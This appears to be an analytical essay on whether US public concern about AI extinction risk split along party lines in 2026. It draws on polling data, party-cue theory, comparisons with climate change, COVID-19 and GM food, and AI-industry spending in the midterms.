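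## Whether concern about AI extinction has split by party in the United States

In September 2026 American politicians began to take sides on the risk of human extinction from AI. President Donald Trump dismissed the danger, and Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, called for a slowdown in AI development. On the party-cue view, these statements should have pushed Democrats and Republicans apart. But liberals were already much more worried than conservatives by mid-September, so at least part of the division probably came before the clearest cues.

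### The trend up to the spring of 2026

Republicans were the more worried party at first. Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, Republicans were about 15 points likelier than Democrats to be more concerned in both 2021 and 2023. By 2025 the parties were level. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the national figures. If the two parties are about the same size, the trend looks roughly like this:

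| Year | Republicans more concerned | Democrats more concerned | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 45% | about 30% | 37% |
| 2023 | about 60% | about 45% | 52% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties. Over the next two years it must have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats, while the national figure hardly moved. By June 2026 the national figure was back at 52%, its level three years earlier.

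Pew's question covers every kind of unease about AI, including worries about jobs and chatbots. YouGov asks specifically how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Its series starts with the 46% figure from April 2023. Later figures come from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), except the late 2024 figure, which MarketingProfs reports.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
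|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points in about a year and a half and then came nearly all the way back. The message view would predict something like this, since there were prominent warnings and calls for a pause in AI development in the spring of 2023. But the share of the country that was concerned never fell below about a third, so concern didn't fade as completely as the effect of a campaign advertisement does.

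In 2023 there was no sign of a political divide on AI extinction risk. YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In another YouGov survey that August, reported by the Miami radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By September 2026, concern had risen 19 points among liberals, to 61%, and fallen one point among conservatives, to 44%.

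It's hard to say when liberals moved. In YouGov's survey of March and April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned about AI ending the human race. The sample included about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points, and the four-point gap may mean nothing. (Independents were lowest partly because 22% of them weren't sure, compared with 12% of Democrats.)

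But a small gap between the parties can hide a large one between liberals and conservatives. Suppose half of Democrats call themselves liberal. If 61% of the liberal half and 43% of the other half were worried, the figure for all Democrats would be 52%, which is what YouGov found. The entire shift among liberals could therefore have happened by April. But the figure would also be 52% if liberal and moderate Democrats were equally worried and liberals shifted only in the summer. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey, which found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, doesn't rule out either possibility.

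By the spring of 2026, the parties had already diverged on some of AI's other dangers. In the same YouGov survey, 54% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were very concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies. The gap was 17 points on job losses and 16 on government surveillance, but only three on the end of the human race and zero on people becoming dependent on technology. The values view would predict this pattern, because Democrats and Republicans have argued about corporate power for generations but had never argued about extinction by AI. The pattern also suggests that as late as April, most people hadn't connected extinction with those older arguments.

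### The September 2026 episode

The warnings that set off the argument came from people who build AI. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to create ways to control the pace of development. In early September, around the time of the dispute over Evan Hubinger's post, safety researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports his claim that the people developing AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade.

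Politicians joined the debate within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September and stressed the American lead over China. The next day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that his company and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company, and asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day.

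On 13 September, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The same day, Jeffries said on television that Congress should act so that "we can slow down", and he cited the chief executives in support.

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that AI and data centers faced a "SICK conspiracy". Two days later, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

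The Republican cue was less clear than those quotations suggest. On the Sunday, Trump also said that guardrails were possible and that he wouldn't downplay people's concerns. On the Monday, Vice President JD Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". A Republican who followed all this could have concluded that the danger is imaginary, or that it is real and the companies are exploiting it.

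The timing of the polls limits what they can show about these cues:

| Poll | Timing |
|---|---|
| YouGov on liberals and conservatives | Published by 15 September |
| Politico | Published on 16 September |
| CBS News | Published by 18 September |
| Economist/YouGov | Interviews on 18–21 September |
| AP-NORC | Interviews on 24–28 September |
| Quinnipiac | Published on 30 September |

The poll that shows the widest division on extinction itself ended within a few days of Trump's first remarks, if not before them, so it came too early to measure the effect of the whole episode. The 19-point rise among liberals was complete, or nearly so, when Jeffries and Van Hollen spoke, so they can hardly have caused it. Only the Economist/YouGov and AP-NORC surveys definitely interviewed people after all the main statements, and neither included YouGov's earlier question about the end of the human race.

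### Concern, policy and trust

Polls taken after the episode show signs of both division and agreement, partly because they asked about different things. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports the Economist/YouGov survey, which asked how serious AI's risks are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults. The best source on trust is Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

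| What people said | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | March–April | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | September | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
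| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | February | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | February | 65% | 53% | 12 |

The jump from 4 points to 24 may not be due entirely to the episode, because the two questions differ. The September question covers all of AI's risks, and the parties already disagreed about several of them in April. The 24-point gap also counts only people who chose the strongest answer. In April, the 20-point gap on the power of technology companies shrank to 4 points when "somewhat concerned" answers were included, because many Republicans had chosen that milder answer. Republicans may have done the same in September. Still, the 24-point gap is wider than any of the April gaps described above, so the parties probably moved further apart on AI's risks in general.

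The partisan gap on regulation predated the episode. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. By the summer those figures had risen to 80% and 58%. Few people in either party thought the government had done too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in the summer). The disagreement was between people who wanted more regulation and people who were content with the current amount, who made up 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats.

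Opposition to local data centers also rose, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. So opinion on AI policy was moving the same way in both parties only weeks before their leaders quarreled in public.

Americans of both parties agree on some goals for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that this included most Democrats and most Republicans. The parties differed more on what to give up for that control. Republicans were more likely to consider competition with China and economic growth highly important, and Democrats were more likely to say the same of environmental harm.

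*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) similarly reports that in Politico's poll, most Americans took the danger to humanity seriously but were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A voter can think extinction quite possible and still oppose a slowdown if they expect China to build the same systems anyway. Trump argued both that the danger isn't real and that the race with China matters more. His supporters seem to have accepted the second claim more readily than the first, and may have believed it before he made it.

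A high national figure can hide a large gap between the parties. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. If everyone were a Democrat or a Republican, in equal numbers, that could mean 73% of each party, or 90% of one and 56% of the other. The poll's result on safety standards leaves less room for a party split. The poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% opposed this. If about three in ten adults are Republicans and every opponent were one of them, about 30% of Republicans would be against it. So even in the most divided case, most Republicans didn't oppose the requirement.

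Most adults don't trust one party over the other on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it, and roughly three in ten of each thought neither was. By Cohen's test of relevance, both parties were still weak guides on AI after two weeks of heavy coverage. This could change quickly if party leaders continue as they have.

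### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

Concern rose 19 points among liberals and did not rise among conservatives. The message view can't explain this by itself. If everyone had heard the same warnings and had little reason to resist them, conservatives should also have become more worried, as Republicans did in Pew's surveys between 2021 and 2023. Attitude polarization doesn't fit either, since the two groups started in nearly the same place and only one moved. The change is a case of sorting, but only sorting by ideology can be shown, because no comparable pair of polls shows how far the parties have separated on extinction.

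Differences in how often people use AI are very unlikely to be a cause, because Democrats and Republicans use it about equally often. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans used it almost every day, while 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans hadn't used it in the past month.

Age doesn't seem to explain why liberals look more worried about extinction. Young adults lean left and have become warier of AI. Pew found that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. But young people haven't become the group most worried about extinction. In 2023 they were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned about it, and by April 2026 the two groups were about level, at 43% and 44%. If anything, this change should have made liberals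 look less worried.

Some of the shift may also have come from worried Americans starting to call themselves liberals, rather than from liberals changing their opinions, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. Out of every 100 liberals in 2023, 42 were concerned. Raising that share to 61% through new members alone would take about 49 of them, all worried, so the group would have had to grow by half in three years. If the group had stayed the same size, 19 of every 100 liberals, all unconcerned, would have had to leave and be replaced by worried people.

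Differences in the news people hear are harder to judge. In the Annenberg survey, 48% of Democrats had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, against 36% of Republicans. The amount of news can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who had heard that much were worried about extinction and nobody else was, the parties would differ by only 12 points, and the real link between news and worry must be much weaker. The content of the news might explain more. If liberals' sources treated AI researchers' warnings as a scandal and conservatives' sources treated them as a sales pitch, their audiences' views could diverge. To test this, researchers would need to record what each group reads and watches.

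The two remaining explanations both involve Trump. One is that people worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust whoever is in charge of it. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after Trump had returned to office, the figures were 61% and 74%.

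Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats under Biden, but not after Trump took office. Concern about the budget deficit followed a similar pattern in Tesler's graphs, with the party that didn't hold the presidency more concerned. Such shifts can be rational. Someone who thinks AI will be safe if a competent government supervises it has reason to raise their estimate of the danger when they lose faith in the government.

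Democrats hadn't lost faith in all regulators. In Pew's 2025 survey, as Tech Brew reports, 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union, compared with 54% and about a third of Republicans. But Democrats had also lost confidence in AI companies, in which the two parties had equal confidence in 2024. Dislike of the president explains this loss less directly, unless Democrats now see the companies as his allies.

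This account has two difficulties. First, Trump had been in office for more than a year by April 2026, and the parties were still only four points apart on extinction, though as shown above that gap could conceal a larger one among liberals. Second, Republicans should have become less concerned about extinction once Trump took office, as their general view of AI improved, but conservatives' concern in September 2026 was almost the same as in 2023.

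The party-cue explanation accounts for that second point better if conservatives hear two messages that roughly cancel out. Suppose a liberal and a conservative both started in 2023 with four considerations for worry and four against, so that each had a 50% chance of giving a worried answer. Over three years, both accept four new warnings from scientists and company insiders. The conservative also accepts four reassurances from politicians and commentators on their own side, such as the claim that slowing down would let China take the lead. On Zaller's formula, the liberal's chance of giving a worried answer rises to 8 in 12, or 67%, while the conservative's stays at 8 in 16, or 50%. Worry would then rise by 17 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, which is very close to what YouGov found.

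With other numbers, the formula could have produced almost any result. But the example shows that leaders' influence can explain an unchanged figure for conservatives, if those leaders talked them out of a rise that would otherwise have happened. It also requires no cue from Democrats, because warnings from researchers would be enough to move liberals, who had no one on their own side telling them not to worry.

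Republican politicians, however, sent mixed messages about AI in those years. Tech Brew describes a growing dispute within the party in 2025 between populists who wanted to restrain AI and allies of Silicon Valley. That summer, 99 senators voted to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI. A conservative who followed politics could have heard both worry and reassurance from the same party. Such mixed messages would help explain why conservatives' concern neither rose nor fell, but they would be a weak cue compared with the one in Cohen's experiment, where 95% of one party voted one way.

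The values view, by contrast, has trouble explaining why the split appeared only after 2023. Liberals and conservatives were equally worried about extinction that year, and their values presumably changed little by 2026, so something else must have changed what the danger meant to them. One possibility is that warnings about AI increasingly involved greedy companies, lost jobs and data centers, which liberals already disliked. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment is a partial precedent, but the individualists in it became more optimistic, and American conservatives haven't.

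Warnings about AI probably reached both liberals and conservatives, but conservatives had more reason to discount them. It is impossible to tell from these polls whether that reason was their leaders' arguments or their confidence in a Republican government, because Trump is both the most vocal Republican on AI and the man in charge of regulating it. If worry depends on which party governs, liberals' worry should fall and conservatives' should rise soon after the next Democratic president takes office. If people are following their leaders' arguments, neither should change until the leaders say something different.

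Pollsters could run a better test sooner by repeating YouGov's extinction question, with breakdowns by both party and ideology, and comparing people who knew what Trump and Jeffries had said with people who didn't. If cues from party leaders drove the split, the gap should be wide among people who knew and narrow among those who didn't. Before September, few people could probably have said where either party stood.

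### Britain

Britain can help separate some of these explanations, because Trump leads neither its government nor any of its parties. Labour, a left-wing party, won the 2024 general election. If people become more worried about AI when the other side governs, British voters on the right should be more worried than those on the left. If Democratic and Republican leaders caused the American split, British voters should divide only if their own leaders do or if they copy American arguments. If left-wing values make people receptive to warnings, the British left should have become more worried, as American liberals did, whoever was in office.

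Britons heard the same warnings in September 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the main warnings and found worry rising. That is consistent with a shared reaction to the warnings, but only figures by party from before and after that week would show whether Britons on the left and right moved together.

NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, suggests that digital skills and income may influence British views on AI regulation more than political orientation does. In the United States, the parties were more than 20 points apart on whether the government had done enough. Part of the difference may be that regulation of business divides American parties much more sharply than British ones. NatCen's finding is tentative, and attitudes to regulation are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, as the American figures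 from the spring of 2026 show.

British opinion on AI can still divide by party, depending on the message. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a test in which people rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages, moment by moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages that did best named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that held nobody accountable did well at first but collapsed when people had time to reflect, and they divided people along party lines. The survey behind the report covered 2,911 adults in December 2025, according to Diffusion's *UK Compass*.

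The messages were about policy, not extinction, and persuasiveness ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind. But the result is a reason to consider whether reassurance, as well as alarm, divides people. In the United States, too, the warnings came mainly from researchers and executives with no obvious party affiliation, while the most prominent reassurance came from a president.

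## What tied earlier risks to party, and whether AI meets the same conditions

In September 2026 the gap between American liberals and conservatives on AI extinction risk was 17 points. The split is too recent for AI polls alone to show whether it will widen or close, but Americans have had longer to argue about other dangers. Climate change divided the parties over decades, and COVID-19 did so within weeks. Genetically modified food has determined opponents in both parties but almost no party gap. Comparing these cases helps separate what makes an opinion firm from what makes it partisan.

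### Climate change

Climate change didn't start as a Democratic cause. When the Republican George H. W. Bush ran for president in 1988, he promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that let developing countries off or seriously harmed the American economy. Gallup has asked for many years whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and the share saying yes was roughly this:

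| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 53 points |

Between 1997 and 2008 the Democratic figure rose by 24 points and the Republican figure fell by only six. Most of the Republican decline came later. Concern about AI extinction has so far followed a similar pattern, rising among liberals and barely changing among conservatives, so conservative opinion may not stay flat.

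One season of public argument between leaders was enough to start the partisan split over climate change, though the initial division was small. In the fall of 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol, and Jon Krosnick and two colleagues interviewed national samples just before and just after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but people held their views more firmly afterwards. Strong Democrats had moved toward the president's position and strong Republicans away from it.

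Merkley and Stecula concluded that messages from Democratic leaders made Republicans more skeptical of climate change. The usual explanation is that Republican politicians and industry-funded groups spread the skepticism. Merkley and Stecula analyzed the text of news coverage to track politicians' messages, and used time-series statistics to check whether changes in those messages came before changes in opinion. Timing can't prove a cause, because some outside event could have moved both, so they also ran an experiment on almost 3,000 people. A cue that the two parties agreed reduced the effect.

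Zaller's model cannot explain this backlash, because in the model people who reject a message keep the attitude they had. The backlash does not contradict Coppock's experiments, which mostly tested arguments, while Merkley and Stecula tested messages from an opposing party. If AI follows the same course, warnings from Democratic leaders would make Republicans less worried even if Republican leaders kept quiet. YouGov's figures for conservatives show no such backlash, but its September 2026 poll came out before most of the Democratic warnings could have had any effect.

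### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best evidence that a new issue can become partisan. Pew surveyed Americans on 10–16 March 2020, about two weeks after health officials found the first signs that the virus was spreading within the United States. At that point, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the population. By July the figures were 85% and 46%. Both parties had become more worried, but the gap between them had grown from 26 points to 39.

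Leaders had divided just as fast. In late February President Trump told a rally that Democrats' criticism of his response was "their new hoax". (He used the same word for the AI companies' warnings in September 2026, according to Garekar (2026), *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.) Jon Green and colleagues analyzed about 30,000 tweets by members of Congress from January to March 2020. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and stressed public health and workers, while Republicans stressed China and business.

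Party cues weren't the only possible cause. The first big outbreaks hit cities such as Seattle and New York, where most people vote Democratic, so Democrats had more reason for alarm. But in Canada, Eric Merkley, one of the researchers on the climate study, and several colleagues looked at tweets by members of Parliament in the same weeks and found none from any party that played down the pandemic. They also found no party divide among Canadian voters in how seriously they took the virus or in social distancing. Canada has left-wing and right-wing voters too, so a difference in values can't have been enough to split a country. This is only one comparison, and the two countries differ in many ways, but it sets a country with conflicting party cues against one without them, which is the contrast needed to test the party-cue view.

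### Genetically modified food

Opinion on genetically modified (GM) food is firm but not tied to party. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) found that 64% of a sample of Americans opposed it. Of those opponents, 71%, or about 45% of everyone surveyed, said they would want it banned however large the benefits and however small the risks. By that test, GM food has far more committed opponents than AI extinction risk has committed worriers.

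Party has little to do with attitudes to GM food. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten people in each party thought it was worse for health than other food. The public also disagrees with scientists about GM food more than about almost any other subject. In 2015 Pew found that 88% of the members of a large American scientific society considered it safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Yet no party took up the doubts of the other 63%. In 2016 the Senate passed a national rule for labeling GM food by 63 votes to 30, with members of both parties on each side.

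The survey by Scott and colleagues has a weakness, because people can easily tell a pollster that nothing would change their minds, and many who say so probably eat GM ingredients every week. Emphatic answers about AI have the same weakness.

### What the partisan cases had in common

Climate change and COVID-19 share four features that GM food lacks. Leaders divided visibly by party, the news repeatedly reported the division, the danger was tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, and few politicians broke with their party.

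| Condition | Climate change | COVID-19 | GM food | AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders divided by party | From the late 1990s | From February 2020 | No | From September 2026 |
| Heavy news coverage of the division | For decades | Daily | Little | For several weeks |
| Tied to matters a party already owns | Regulation, energy | Government orders, the president's record | Weakly | Partly |
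| Little dissent inside the parties | Only after about 2008 | Mostly | No | No |

The date in the climate column reflects the position of John McCain, the 2008 Republican nominee, who supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Republican opinion fell furthest after Republican politicians who shared his position had become rare.

These conditions come from only three cases, and the partisan ones have other features in common. Climate change and COVID-19, for instance, both led to policies that cost people money or limited their freedom, whereas avoiding GM food costs a shopper a little extra at most. Slowing AI would be costly too, so on that reading AI looks more like the partisan cases.

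### Whether leaders have divided, and whether people know

Until recently, the parties had no positions on AI for the public to follow. Battiston and colleagues found that parties had said little about AI and automation by late 2024, and suggested several reasons. Populist parties look for subjects on which the public takes extreme positions, but public positions on AI appeared moderate. Center-left parties traditionally offer redistribution and center-right parties offer regulation, but messages about AI didn't clearly raise demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies. Nobody knew who would win or lose from AI, so parties couldn't tell which voters to court.

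The experiment by Battiston and colleagues also suggested that politicians' statements about AI could discourage people from signing petitions. Participants could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, one in favor of AI and automation, one against, and one balanced. Reading an optimistic statement from a politician lowered the share willing to sign any petition by 3 percentage points, and a balanced one lowered it by 3.5. A pessimistic statement made no difference. Of the people who signed in public, 52% chose the balanced petition. The team concluded that new technologies might not polarize the public as earlier economic shocks had.

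That conclusion described a period when nothing forced politicians to speak. The warnings from inside the AI companies in September 2026 did, and within days Trump and leading Democrats had taken opposite sides. News reports made the contrast clear enough that a reader could learn which party stood where from a headline. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, used the headline "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes" and judged agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year.

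A day later the same outlet, Axios, published a story with the opposite message. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill. People who followed the news in those weeks heard conflicting accounts of whether AI divided the parties.

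It is harder to say how many people were listening for party positions. In Battiston and colleagues' follow-up, around the turn of 2025, about a quarter of participants said they had looked up a political leader's view on AI or automation since the first survey. That share may be too high a guide to the wider public, because people overstate how much they look things up and these participants had already answered a long questionnaire on the subject. No published poll from the fall of 2026 seems to have asked Americans which party is more worried about AI extinction, the simplest question about this condition.

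### Whether AI is attached to old quarrels

*How New Issues Become Polarized* is the most detailed study of how AI picks up partisan meaning. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff name four things that can set off a party split over a new issue: how people define the problem, what kind of law they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the history of four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

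The survey found agreement on AI in general and disagreement wherever it touched an older dispute:

| State legislators who thought | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
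| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |

The sample was small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and only about 2% of the invited legislators took part. A gap of less than about 18 points could be due to chance, but the gaps in the last three rows are all much larger.

The four laws show how the triggers work. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and some legislators denied the problem existed. The sponsor, a Republican, then dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias but kept a rule that its workings must be open to inspection. That rule was hard to call left-wing, and the bill passed unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers,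 whose business depends on defendants needing bail, also strongly supported the bill and helped draft it.

Illinois, by contrast, moved from bipartisan agreement toward a party split. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review interview videos. In 2021 an amendment required some companies to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. It carried no penalties, but a bloc of Republicans voted against it.

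Colorado passed two laws on AI a year apart. In the 2021 debate on AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified on one side, and insurers and chambers of commerce on the other. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, on facial recognition in policing and schools, six academics testified for restrictions and only two witnesses testified against. Republicans split, and some who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one, although it was stricter.

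These results can be applied to extinction risk with some care. Defining the problem as extinction is close to ideal for cooperation, because the issue is new and neither party has a history with it. The danger comes from the other three triggers. A pause or a licensing system is the kind of formal regulation that Republican legislators liked less, whereas testing and disclosure are closer to the Illinois law of 2019. Chief executives were among the people giving the warnings in September 2026, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* lists technology executives, along with civil rights groups, as speakers who can make one party wary. Academics could voice the same concern with less risk, but they can't offer politicians a consensus, because researchers disagree about AI extinction far more than climate scientists do about warming.

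The policy area in which Congress handles extinction risk matters most, and it isn't settled. If Congress deals with the risk alongside data centers, layoffs and the power of large companies, the issue will take on the party divisions over all three. If it treats AI as a matter of national security, the obvious older frame is competition with China, which Trump has already used to argue against a slowdown.

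Views on AI's economic effects are already linked to party. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues. They sorted people into four groups by what they thought AI would do to prices, products and jobs. Those who saw a threat favored policies that would delay or prevent job losses, while the optimists favored retraining and education, and the groups lined up with party preference. Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit this division. Their questions were about the economy, though, and in the spring of 2026 YouGov found the parties much further apart on job losses than on extinction. Politicians or news reports would have to present AI's economic effects and extinction as a single problem to link the two.

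The legislative evidence ends in 2022, before ChatGPT had any effect on politics, and covers only bills that passed, so it can't show which triggers killed a bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff think the period of easy cooperation was already ending as developers' lobbying became better organized and AI became tied to issues one party owned.

### Dissent inside the parties

AI fails this condition more clearly than any of the others. A few days after Trump dismissed the danger, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relays Politico's report that Hawley's campaign against AI had exposed a split in the party. *Senator Bernie Sanders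 and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) describes how Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, called for more oversight of AI at the same time as Sanders, a left-wing senator.

The Trump administration's record on regulating AI is mixed. Garekar notes that in June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The same month, Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

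Democrats are divided too, though over how much to regulate. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules, and reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut a draft plan backed by members of both parties. A voter who heard about this dispute would still learn that Democrats want AI regulated. Republicans disagree about whether the danger is real, which makes their party's position less clear to voters than the Democrats' position.

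Zaller's formula illustrates how much dissent can matter. Suppose everyone starts with four considerations for worry and four against, then accepts ten statements from their own party's politicians. If all ten Blue statements are warnings, a Blue supporter's chance of giving a worried answer rises to 14 in 18, or 78%. If all ten Green statements are dismissive, a Green supporter's chance falls to 4 in 18, or 22%, and the gap is 56 points. If four of the ten Green statements are warnings from dissenters, the Green figure is 8 in 18, or 44%, and the gap is 33 points. A minority of Green politicians speaking out would therefore cut the gap by two-fifths, as long as Green supporters hear them that often.

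Republican voters don't simply follow their party's leaders on AI policy, either. Republican leaders in Congress had tried twice to pass a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI, known as preemption, when the Institute for Family Studies reported an experiment on it in January 2026. In a survey of almost 6,200 people, the institute told each participant about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, supporting preemption made his voters less likely to vote for a Republican candidate. In other states, Republican-leaning voters were neutral or mildly favorable.

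The institute campaigns against preemption, and it admits that people's reports of how they would vote are unreliable. But it chose the positions at random, so the difference between them should be real. The same survey removed the speakers' names from its quotations, so the 44% who agreed with Hawley's attack on AI as an enemy of working people were responding to his words alone.

### Campaign money and the midterms

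The elections of November 2026 could have tied AI firmly to one party, most likely through campaign money. Oil and gas companies have long given mostly to Republicans, and their donations gave voters a cue about climate change as well as paying for advertisements. AI money has gone to both parties.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, did most of the spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) describes both. Leading the Future, which received large donations from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which is backed by Anthropic and unrelated to the polling company of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. Each network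 has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Counts of the total range from $72 million to $79 million.

The largest fight took place inside one party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million (42%) of it on a single Democratic contest in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters in that district learned a lot about AI politics, but not how Democrats and Republicans differ on it.

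After the primaries the networks pulled back. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so most voters in close contests probably saw few of their advertisements. One exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname is a party cue that ties AI to Republicans through data centers, which people can see for themselves.

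The election results are weak evidence of how voters judged AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted the two industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But Stan reports that most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them, as would happen in a Democratic landslide even if nobody had thought about AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, lists 11 candidates whom populist opponents of AI had targeted. All 11 lost, but those losses call for the same caution.

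Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to the vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it didn't decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim's view better fits two polling results. When pollsters asked voters in October to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, at most about one in fifty named AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but it's easy to say yes to such a question about any subject that bothers you, and this one combined AI with data centers.

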